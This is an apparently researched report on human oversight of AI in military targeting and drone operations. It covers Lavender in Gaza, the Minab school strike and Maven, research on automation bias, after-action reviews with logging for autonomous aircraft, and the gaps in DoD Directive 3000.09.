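The best-known allegation of hurried review concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. For an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. By their account, staff checked a sample of several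 hundred names early in the war, found about 90% correct, and then received approval to use the lists widely.

These sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a female voice on the phone meant the software had made a mistake. The officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name.

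The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions in international law and the military's own rules.

Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required an independent examination and some officers skipped it under pressure. But they conflict on whether software judged who was a militant, and no outsider has inspected the system to settle this. The officers spoke anonymously, mainly about the early part of the war. Similar accounts from six people are significant evidence, but they can't show how common those practices were across the military.

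If the officers are right, the 20-second limit was only part of the problem. At that rate, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, whereas ten minutes each would take more than 6,000. But a longer check would have helped only if the officers had examined more informative evidence. A 10% error rate across the list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking for a male voice would not clear any of the men among them. Automation bias also doesn't fully explain this, because the officers described a permitted procedure, not a lapse in concentration.

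### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although by early March a preliminary internal review had found that its forces were probably responsible.

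US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, ordered an investigation. The Pentagon has not released the report, and in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay it until after the elections at the earliest. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

Accounts of the deadly strike on a school in Iran agree that the target record was wrong. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and satellite pictures show walls and separate entrances by 2017. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that staff reviewed the building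 several more times without anyone correcting the entry. It also reports that Central Command vetted targets before the war, but the site was still on the list as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

People have disagreed much more about the role of AI, particularly the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

| Question | What sources report |
|---|---|
| **Did the site pass through Maven?** | Yes. Officials involved in the investigation say staff fed it in, wrongly classified, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. |
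| **Did AI wrongly identify the school as a military site?** | No source establishes this. The classification was years old and came from people. |
| **Did staff rely too much on Maven?** | The officials say some at Central Command did, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. |
| **Was Maven supposed to do that?** | Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. |
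| **Did a language model rank this target?** | Unknown. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications, but not that it did so for the school. |

The last row draws on Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Early accounts mostly did not blame the software. In March, before the investigation had finished, former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human analysts had missed both changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make that error. Their account of how the error began is compatible with the later finding that staff relied on Maven to catch it.

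The finding about Maven resembles an omission error, in which people take the absence of a warning as reassurance. The officials don't know why staff expected Maven to warn them. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract. That would be consistent with a gap in briefing, but nobody has said that a briefing was missing.

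However, three sources told CNN that the targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two said that commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Accepting an output because no warning appeared is a different failure from overriding a warning, and the two need different remedies. Different people may have been responsible for each, and the unreleased report may explain how the two are related.

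Other safeguards had weakened. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. Such a review was customary but not required, and officials don't know whether it would have caught the mistake. Staff had also used Maven to reduce work on target lists from hours to several minutes. In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

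TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing reported since contradicts him. People approved the strike on the school, so the debate is now about how much their approval meant.

### The hearing in Washington

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard five witnesses on that question on 16 September 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). They were researchers and advocates, one of them a former military officer, and they spoke about AI targeting in general as well as about Minab.

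Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as reported in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited means of finding out whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians, and proposed that the Pentagon's annual casualty reports record whether AI was involved.

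Joseph Chapa, a former officer, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous systems are. He wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular place, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against blaming AI for everything, since it can also verify intelligence and detect changes in images. He added that if commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that limit.

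The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. Two young men fired a machine gun from a car near a US Army patrol. The squad leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison used evidence that a target list would leave out, although we can't tell from one fortunate decision how often soldiers judge such moments correctly.

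### Which countermeasures work?

An operator can record their own answer before seeing the software's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation straight away, but people liked the most helpful designs least.

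But Holbrook's participants also judged first, and they still gave way. Judging first seems to need a set response to disagreement, because otherwise the person simply switches. A unit could require a third check whenever the two answers differ. In the earlier example of a 70% operator and a 90% aid, that would mean checking 34 cases in 100 and would catch seven of the aid's ten mistakes. In the other three, the person and the aid give the same wrong answer, so nothing would trigger a check.

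Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make planted errors during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and more checking did not guarantee that people would catch a wrong diagnosis. Planted errors also counter a separate problem, people's tendency to miss rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

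Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert. A targeting team could similarly plant wrong records in exercises, but planting them in live target lists would be reckless unless the software removed each one before anyone could act on it. The errors should also vary, because crews trained only on mislabelled trucks may miss other mistakes.

An extra reviewer or a repeated query isn't a second source if it relies on the same database as the original output. At Minab, the school's website, current satellite images and the analyst's note would have been separate evidence. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with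 public sites such as Google Maps will also catch anomalies.

No experiment described here has tested a compulsory second source in targeting, so the case for requiring one rests on cases like Minab and on the lower chance that two independent sources are both wrong. It may still be the most useful measure, because a reviewer can look for disagreements between the sources. However, staff may come to trust the new checker as they trusted Maven. Operators would need to know exactly which sources it compares and how old they are.

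A compulsory pause before approving a strike does little harm when the target is a building and a great deal when it is an incoming missile. The school could not move, so the time pressure came from the war plan. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a serious reason for speed but doesn't apply equally to every target on a list. Staff could sort targets by how long they can wait and hold back any whose records are out of date. A delay achieves much less if it brings no new evidence, as the 20-second checks for a male voice suggest.

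**Feedback on past decisions.** People can't learn how far to trust a system if they never find out whether it was right, and if they find out late, they can draw the wrong conclusion. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 video game players who commanded aircraft in a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to attack, and another recommended how many to keep for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw the final score only at the end of each game. They changed their strategy more after a defeat than after a win, but they often misjudged which decisions had caused the defeat and tended to blame one of the advisers.

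The study was small and its participants were gamers, but the same problem is harder for a targeting cell, which may learn the result weeks later or never. Feedback is most likely to help when it concerns a single decision, such as "you accepted this label at 14:05, and the vehicle was a bus", but someone first has to find out what the vehicle was. At the hearing, Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon is verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

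## How is an autonomous mission debriefed?

A drone crew can start learning what went wrong as soon as the drone lands, unlike a targeting cell. Soldiers do this in an after-action review, a structured discussion of what they planned, what happened, why, and what to change. The US Army devised the method in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training, and medical teams and firefighters have since adopted it. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found these reviews had a moderate benefit overall.

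### The steps of a review

The review leader decides before the exercise how to collect data during it, and compiles the data before the discussion begins. The review then follows a set order.

1. The leader explains the rules and goes over the training objectives.
2. The commander restates the mission and what they intended to happen. The commander of the opposing force may do the same, and the group looks at the doctrine that applied.
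3. The group establishes what happened. The leader asks open questions, draws out different points of view and sums up until everyone agrees on one account.
4. The group discusses why it happened, concentrating on the main shortcomings.
5. The group suggests improvements and agrees a plan for future training.

Suppose a drone crew reported a bus as a military truck. In the debrief, the commander can restate the plan as usual and the operator can describe what they saw and did, but only recordings can show what the drone did.

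The way pilots debrief each other does not work when the group asks why a drone acted as it did. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the US Air Force unit that works out how to use uncrewed wingmen, the Experimental Operations Unit, described the method in a panel discussion transcribed as the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Pilots ask a wingman why he did something, and keep asking until they reach an error of perception, decision or execution. A pilot who turned too late may not have seen the enemy aircraft, may have seen it and thought it harmless, or may have judged it correctly and made the turn badly. Each error needs different training. Nobody can question a drone in this way. Some software can generate an answer, but it may have little to do with what made the drone turn.

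Planning improvements is also harder because, unlike a pilot, a drone will behave the same way next time unless developers change its software. Jensen would like crews to send a complaint to the vendor after a flight and load the fix the next morning, though he said this might be some way off. If it happens, what a crew learns about the software's quirks in an evening could be out of date by the next flight.

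Human testimony has faults too. Two of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner flying at speeds it never reached. Engineers can give software the same inputs again and see whether it makes the same mistake, which nobody can do with a pilot, but they need a complete log to do this.

### What the log must contain

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| **Sensor inputs**, at the quality the model received | Engineers can't rerun the decision. Video compressed for the radio link may lack details the model used. |
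| **Software version and settings**, with the time of each change | Engineers may test the wrong software, or not realise that someone had raised the confidence threshold. |
| **All labels and confidence scores**, including those too low to display | Reviewers can't tell a vehicle the model missed from one it found but did not show. |
| **What the screen showed** | Reviewers have to guess what the operator saw. |
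| **Operator actions**, including zooming in and changing mode | An operator who checked carefully looks the same as one who clicked at once. |
| **Link status** | Reviewers may blame the operator for ignoring a warning that never arrived. |
| **Orders and limits** entered before launch | A drone that kept to a wrongly typed boundary looks faulty. |
| **Times**, from synchronised clocks | Reviewers can't tell what happened first. |

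Reviewers need to know which software version was flying the aircraft at each point in a mission, because it can change mid-flight. During a February 2026 flight of Anduril's YFQ-44A drone, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew a series of test tasks and Anduril's own software then repeated them, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*. If the log had named only one program, reviewers would have credited that program with both runs.

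### Tracing one wrong identification

This invented example returns to the drone over the snowy road. The drone now runs software version 4.2. The crew reported a military truck near the sawmill, but an analyst later found that it was a bus. The log contains these entries.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| **10:42:00** | Drone | Vehicle 7: "truck", 91% |
| **10:42:03** | Drone | Link lost |
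| **10:42:08** | Drone | Vehicle 7 turns side-on: "bus", 88% |
| **10:42:12** | Console | Operator accepts vehicle 7 |
| **10:42:15** | Drone | Link restored |

According to the log, the software corrected its label from truck to bus four seconds before the operator accepted the old label. The correction could not reach the console because the link was down, and the screen had frozen on the old picture. The main fault was therefore in the console, which should have marked the picture as out of date and refused to let the operator accept an old label. Without the log, the crew would probably blame the software for mistaking a bus for a truck, and developers would train it on more buses.

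This conclusion depends on the clocks being accurate. The console recorded the click but not what was on the screen, so reviewers have to work that out from the timestamps. If the console's clock was five seconds slow, the operator actually clicked at 10:42:17, after the link came back. The box would have read "bus" by then, so the mistake would have been the operator's.

The pilots' categories describe errors by one person, so they don't fit this case well. The drone had the right label when the operator made the wrong decision, and the failure was in the interaction between them.

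Engineers would still want to know why the first label was wrong. They would run the 10:42:00 image through version 4.2 to confirm that it gives "truck" at 91%. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete or lists the wrong version. They would also run the image through version 4.1 to check whether the update introduced the error. Suppose both versions give "truck", but the label changes to "bus" when the engineers edit the snow off the roof. One edited image is weak evidence, but if the same edit corrects the label for most of 50 other snow-covered buses, snow on the roof is probably the cause.

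### Do replays help?

The US Army Research Laboratory has worked on replay tools for teams of soldiers and robots. Taberski, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Human-Autonomy Team Dynamics Through the Development of a Global After-Action Review Technology*, describe a web-based system that quickly turns large amounts of sensor data into pictures for the review. A later tool, the Toolkit for Continuous Assessment of Teams (T-CAT), shows mission data during or after the mission. Users can mark events as they happen, so they don't have to search hours of recordings to find them. Brewer (2023), in *Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams*, argues that the Army needs such tools because current assessments use scripted scenarios, which are expensive and infrequent. His presentation explains the design but gives no test results.

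Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested a replay tool in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*. Sixty-six people, aged about 24 on average, each supervised two simulated self-driving ground vehicles. They took over when a vehicle needed help, corrected its mistakes in marking yellow cars, and counted objects in photographs as a distraction. An experimenter then went over four moments from the run with them, and they supervised the vehicles again on a new map.

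Participants had one of three kinds of review. Some watched a replay in the Virtual Spectator Interface, which colours the road by hazard level, outlines each vehicle to show whether it was driving itself, and displays the person's own steering and braking. Others watched a plain screen recording, and the rest only heard a spoken description. The table shows the average improvement from the first run to the second.

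| Review | Task performance | Situation awareness | Situation awareness, people who started below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virtual Spectator Interface** | 24% | 19% | 72% |
| **Screen recording** | 16% | 10% | 22% |
| **Spoken description** | 20% | 20% | 42% |

None of these differences between formats was statistically significant. The differences in the last column are large, but they come from only 28 people, and differences that large would appear about one time in ten if the formats worked equally well. Everyone had some form of review, so practice alone could explain the improvement, as Dallas and colleagues acknowledge. The study does not show that a unit needs special software, since a person talking through the mission did about as well.

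### Structured questions

The format of the replay may matter less than the questions people ask about it. Dodge and colleagues adapted the Army's review so that one person can assess an AI system. The person says what they think should happen next before watching the system act, then explains what it did and why. They also say what they would change and whether they would let the system make such decisions for them. They repeat this every few decisions.

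Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version of this process with 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. The participants watched an AI player lose a game built on StarCraft II and looked for problems in its play. The researchers had selected ten faults that arose naturally in the AI, and exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice. In one, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could make them and each building makes one per round.

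All participants could see the same diagram of the moves the AI had considered and what it predicted would happen next. About half also used the structured process, which had them answer set questions and finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and let them label the problems they found.

| Average per person | With the structured process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems reported** | 13.2 | 6.3 |
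| **Share of the ten faults found** | 23% | 8% |
| **Share of reports that matched a fault** | 18% | 12% |

Khanna and colleagues write that the structured group was almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, and the difference between 8% and 23% is closer to threefold. The structured group also spent longer on the task, which may account for some of the gain, although its members didn't report a higher workload.

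The result is encouraging for armed forces because the participants found faults by using what they knew about the game. A drone crew could notice that the software predicted more battery on arrival than the drone had at launch, without knowing how the software works. But even the structured group missed more than three-quarters of the faults in a two-hour session. More than four in five of its reports matched none of the ten faults, although some may have been fair criticism of the AI's play. Developers would have to check five or six reports to find one real fault.

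The participants also knew that the AI would lose. Crews have less reason to look for faults after a mission that went well, so they may never learn that the software chose the right vehicle for a bad reason. Units could choose some successful missions at random and review them as thoroughly as failed ones.

### Questioning an uncrewed wingman

The US Air Force wants pilots to question its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) much as they question each other. At the panel discussion, Jensen called debriefing autonomy "kind of the hard problem to solve". When his unit first tried to review flights, software engineers had to search the code for answers. "We can't have the dude in the corner searching through the code," he said in February 2026, as Pflughoeft reported in Aerospace America. He wants to ask a language model what the software did at a given time and place, and why.

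The need is practical because operators now fly these aircraft without developers beside them. Members of Jensen's unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in an April 2026 exercise where no engineers or test pilots controlled the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the purchasing programme, said at the panel that the debriefing tool is part of the weapon system. His staff were using a laboratory to find out which commands and parts of the software's logic they could extract for the tool.

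MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, is building such a tool, the Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine (ARCADE). It takes in the mission plan and flight data and answers pilots' questions about them, according to the Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*. The Laboratory delivered a prototype to Jensen's unit in early July for testing. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, says pilots could work out the answers from the raw data, but a debrief may involve dozens of questions and the tool could save a lot of time.

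ARCADE grew out of a Lincoln Laboratory research project that also produced a tool called After-Action Explanation. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, built for the video game Minecraft, where a person and an AI have 15 minutes to build a house together. Afterwards the person can watch synchronised video from both points of view, jump to marked events and type questions to GPT-4, a language model. For example, if the AI kept chopping wood after the person had enough of it, the person could ask what phase of its plan the AI was in.

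In this tool, GPT-4 receives a description of the mission, a log of events and the time the person is looking at, but not the video. One of the AI players follows a decision tree, a fixed set of branching rules, and the log records which branch it took, so GPT-4 can look up the real reason for that player's actions. A learned model that steers an aircraft has no such branches to record, so a language model's account of its reasons would be a guess that fits the log. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate.

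Andrew Heier, who leads the ARCADE programme, says that it has problems with invented answers and bias, and that commercial language models don't use the same language as Air Force pilots. He says his team has made progress on these problems, but the Laboratory's account gives no accuracy figures. Small error rates add up over a long debrief. If a tool answers 95% of questions correctly and its mistakes are independent, a debrief with 40 questions will contain two wrong answers on average, and the chance that all 40 answers are right is about 13%.

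Engineers can check some explanations by changing the recorded inputs. If the tool attributes a turn to an enemy radar, for example, they can delete the radar from the inputs and rerun the software in a simulator. If the aircraft still turns at the same point, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. This check takes too long to do for every question, but it would be worthwhile for any answer that might lead to a change in software or tactics. As with planning tools, the tool's answers should also link to the records behind them.

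Gu and colleagues have proposed a good test of this approach. People would complete three building tasks while the researchers introduced faults into the AI's perception, decisions or actions. The researchers would then compare how well people identified the fault with and without the explanation tool after each task. The paper reports no results. An armed force could run a similar test before buying a debriefing tool by planting faults in recorded flights.

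### From the debrief to the next flight

A finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In the bus example, the company that makes the console needs to hear about the frozen screen, and the model's developers need the pictures of snow-covered buses. The next crew needs to hear about both problems before take-off, since neither will be fixed by then. The briefer could tell them not to accept a label while the link is down and to have a second person check anything the software labels as a truck.

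Crews report only the mistakes they notice. If operators never look outside the boxes that the software draws on the video, developers won't hear about the vehicles it missed, and retraining may make the labels more accurate without improving detection. Reviewers could watch ten random minutes of each flight with the boxes and labels off and record what the software missed.

Developers should keep some of the pictures for testing. They could train the model on 25 of the snow-covered bus pictures and test it on the other 25, preferably taken on a different day and road.

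They also need to check what else the retraining changed. Suppose the new version corrects 40 labels in a set of 1,000 test pictures but gets 25 wrong that used to be right. Accuracy has risen by 1.5 percentage points, which a change notice might reasonably call an improvement. But if those 25 pictures all show trucks under trees, a crew flying over a forest would be better off with the old version. Finding such errors takes time, and US policy requires retesting of some software changes, so an overnight fix is more realistic for a display setting than for a retrained model.

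The Army has considered having soldiers do some of the retraining. Lane and Rexwinkle (2023), in *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, describe research on methods that would let soldiers quickly adapt a system in the field between missions, with little data and without experts. This could help a unit that meets a new kind of vehicle. But units would soon have different versions, and a lesson from one unit might be wrong for another. A mistake in the debrief could also go straight into the software. Gu and colleagues suggest using a person's conversation with the explanation tool to update an AI's behaviour, which would be risky if the tool had given a false reason.

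Testers can use the same records. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that Air Force operational testers observed a multi-day exercise by Jensen's unit at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, who commands the test centre, said that testers can use data from such exercises to inform fielding decisions much earlier than usual. Exercises show how crews use a system, but only in the conditions they happen to meet, so testers would still need to try conditions such as snow or jamming deliberately.

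Accident investigators, unlike everyone else, want the software to stay as it was. Before anyone installs an update, the unit should copy the log and keep the exact software version that was running. Otherwise the fault could disappear before investigators learn what caused it.

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A drone crashed shortly after take-off. Its maker, General Atomics, traced the cause to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, changed the software and resumed flights, as Ryan reported in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The autopilot was newly designed, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. It keeps the aircraft flying, while separate mission software chooses the tactics, so a debrief that covered only tactics could have missed the fault. The public explanation comes from the company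 whose software failed, so outsiders can't easily judge whether there were other causes.

Investigators who look for someone to blame can also damage the debrief. An operator who fears a reprimand for admitting a hasty click has good reason to say nothing. The log still records the click, but only the operator can explain that they were answering two radio calls at the time.

### Too much data, or none

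Full logs are very large. A high-definition colour camera that records 30 pictures a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour without compression. Compressing the video for a radio link at ten megabits a second reduces this to 4.5 gigabytes an hour, but may lose details that affected a label. A drone could keep full-quality pictures from only a few seconds around each label, operator action and loss of link. It should also keep some from random times, because a vehicle that the software misses doesn't trigger a recording.

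People also have limited time to go through the data. Lane and Rexwinkle wrote that the data from teams of soldiers and machines were "too complex to be actionable". Software can do some of the sorting. *After Action Review*, an article on the US Army's review methods, describes an earlier tool that prepared material for the discussion during the training exercise. A tool that picks out important moments may miss one, so reviewers also need access to the rest of the recording.

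A lost aircraft may leave no log. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own records, so the crew has only what the drone transmitted. A jammed drone transmits little or nothing, although its actions are the ones the crew would most like to know about.

Such losses can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 60 come back, and the logs of five show a serious navigation error. The error rate appears to be about 8%. If 12 of the 40 lost drones had the same error, the true rate is 17%, and some of those 12 may have been lost because of it. Drones could send a short record of each decision while the link works, including the time, the software version, the label and a small picture. Units should also report the number of missing logs next to any error rate.

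Finally, a company may control the log. If only the vendor's software can read the file, the crew can't debrief without the vendor, which then decides what its customer learns about its product's mistakes. The CCA programme has more than one supplier of mission software, so pilots could also face a different log format for each. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force has now ordered two aircraft designs into production, from General Atomics and Anduril. The Air Force has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, which could require a common log format, immediate access for the crew and investigators, and archived copies of every software version the aircraft has flown.

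## What do United States rules require of training and documentation?

A contract can give the Air Force access to a drone's log, but the Pentagon's own rules mostly determine what the crew must learn and which tests the drone must pass before combat. The central rule is Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive without a vote in Congress.

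The directive covers only weapons. It doesn't cover the camera drone over the snowy road, and it apparently doesn't cover software like Maven that proposes targets but doesn't fire weapons.

### Directive 3000.09 by paragraph

These are the parts of the Department of Defense text that matter most to operators.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Weapons it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **1.2.a.(3)** | The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
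| **2.9.b.(7)** | The armed service certifies that operators have had training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. | All |
| **2.9.b.(8)** | The service sets up training and reviews it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. | All |
| **Section 3** | The service tests the system, tests later changes to it, and watches for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests. | All |
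| **4.1.d** | Three senior officials verify the training, interface and tests before fielding. | Only autonomous weapons that need senior review |
| **4.2** | The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. | The same |

The interface rule fits one of the Patriot failures quite well. The department's example of an understandable interface clearly indicates what operators need to do and what the system will do by itself, which the tactical director needed to know on 2 April 2003. But the rule requires feedback only on status, the first of the three levels in the Army's transparency model, so a screen could meet it without showing a confidence score or the reason for any proposal.

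Paragraph 1.2.a.(2) adds that technologies and data sources should be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The department doesn't define who is relevant, and "explainable by" describes an ability to explain rather than a right to be given explanations. A service could probably comply if its engineers can explain the software and the crew can't.

The certification rule also offers limited protection, because the service certifies that operators "have been trained", and the Army could truthfully have certified that about the Patriot crews in 2003. The next paragraph of the rules is a better safeguard because it covers operators' understanding of the system's limits in realistic conditions, which rote drills against generic threats would not have taught them.

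### Exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the second approval. They must verify that crews have adequate training and use it, and that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgment, which is a higher standard than certification. They also check that someone is monitoring the system for changes in its surroundings and data, and that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

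Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. Phalanx clearly qualifies for the exemption. Patriot, the kind of weapon involved in the 2003 shootdowns, probably does too, which would mean that its crews' training gets no senior check. Missile defence needs speed during an attack, but that is a poor reason for the exemption because officials could check the training years earlier.

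The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons has a similar weakness. Tan points out that some weapons can run autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Commanders must not use such a weapon autonomously without specific approval, so the limit depends on the crew knowing which mode they may use. Training therefore matters a great deal, but no senior official has to check it.

The waiver covers the senior review, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and certify its operators. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence law for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, and an earlier law requires yearly reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. The public learns much less. DefenseScoop (2023) asked for months how the department was carrying out the reviews, and officials would not say.

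### What the directive leaves open

The directive sets no minimum training hours or pass mark, and it has no specific rule that operators must retrain after a software update. It uses the word "periodically" without giving an interval. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a Phalanx crew and a pilot directing uncrewed wingmen need different amounts of training. But the department could require each service to set and record its own figures, and it doesn't.

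The interface rule depends on those missing figures, because whether "trained operators" can readily understand a screen depends on how much training they have had. A manufacturer could defend a confusing display by assuming a longer course than the crew will take.

An instructor could set a simple pass mark by planting ten wrong labels in a training flight and requiring the operator to catch at least eight. If the operator's chance of catching each error is independent of the others, someone who usually catches 90% of errors would pass 93% of the time, and someone who catches 60% would pass 17% of the time. With only five planted errors and a pass mark of four, the weaker operator would pass about a third of the time. The test must also count the correct labels that operators reject, or an operator could pass by rejecting every label.

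Suppose the snow drone were armed and fired only at vehicles the operator picks. When developers release version 4.2, section 3 requires "appropriate" tests to make sure that critical safety features still work. The service must also watch for changes in the operating environment, so a move from desert to snow should prompt more testing. That testing could well reveal the main danger on that flight, provided someone notices that the move matters. But no paragraph specifically requires anyone to tell the crew which errors have changed, or to retrain them before the next periodic review.

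The Pentagon must document any decision that a weapon doesn't need senior review, and it must complete a legal review. Its AI principles, which apply to these weapons, call for auditable data sources and documentation. None of this requires anyone to give the crew a model card or a change notice.

A newer rule does require a record of AI models, but it seems to be about AI that helps programmers. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An investigator could use the record to find out which tool wrote part of the drone's autopilot, but probably not which photographs trained its truck detector.

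These gaps matter because the Pentagon holds operators and their commanders, rather than the software, responsible for using AI lawfully, as an official told NOTUS in June 2026 (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is fair if operators have had a real chance to learn what the software gets wrong.

The same official said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. This is wrong, since the directive sets out how an autonomous weapon can be approved. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the same mistake by a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise each engagement. If the people in charge of such weapons misunderstand the policy, their training courses may repeat the mistake.

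### Who writes the detail

The directive divides the work among many offices.

| Office | What it writes or oversees |
|---|---|
| **Under secretary for personnel and readiness** | Policy for training individuals, units and staffs |
| **Military departments and Special Operations Command** | Courses, tactics and doctrine for each system, and the certification of operators |
| **Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff** | Joint doctrine and training for operations that involve several services |
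| **Under secretary for research and engineering** | Standards for testing during development, and courses for testers |
| **Director of operational test and evaluation** | Standards for realistic testing, and for collecting data after fielding |
| **Chief digital and AI officer** | Guidance on testing AI in weapons |

Each military service provides its own operators' courses, within a policy set by the under secretary for personnel. The people who know how the software fails are mostly in the test offices, and the directive doesn't specify how their results should reach the instructors.

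The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems gives testers more detailed instructions. It doesn't cover generative AI, so testers have less guidance for a planning tool built on a language model.

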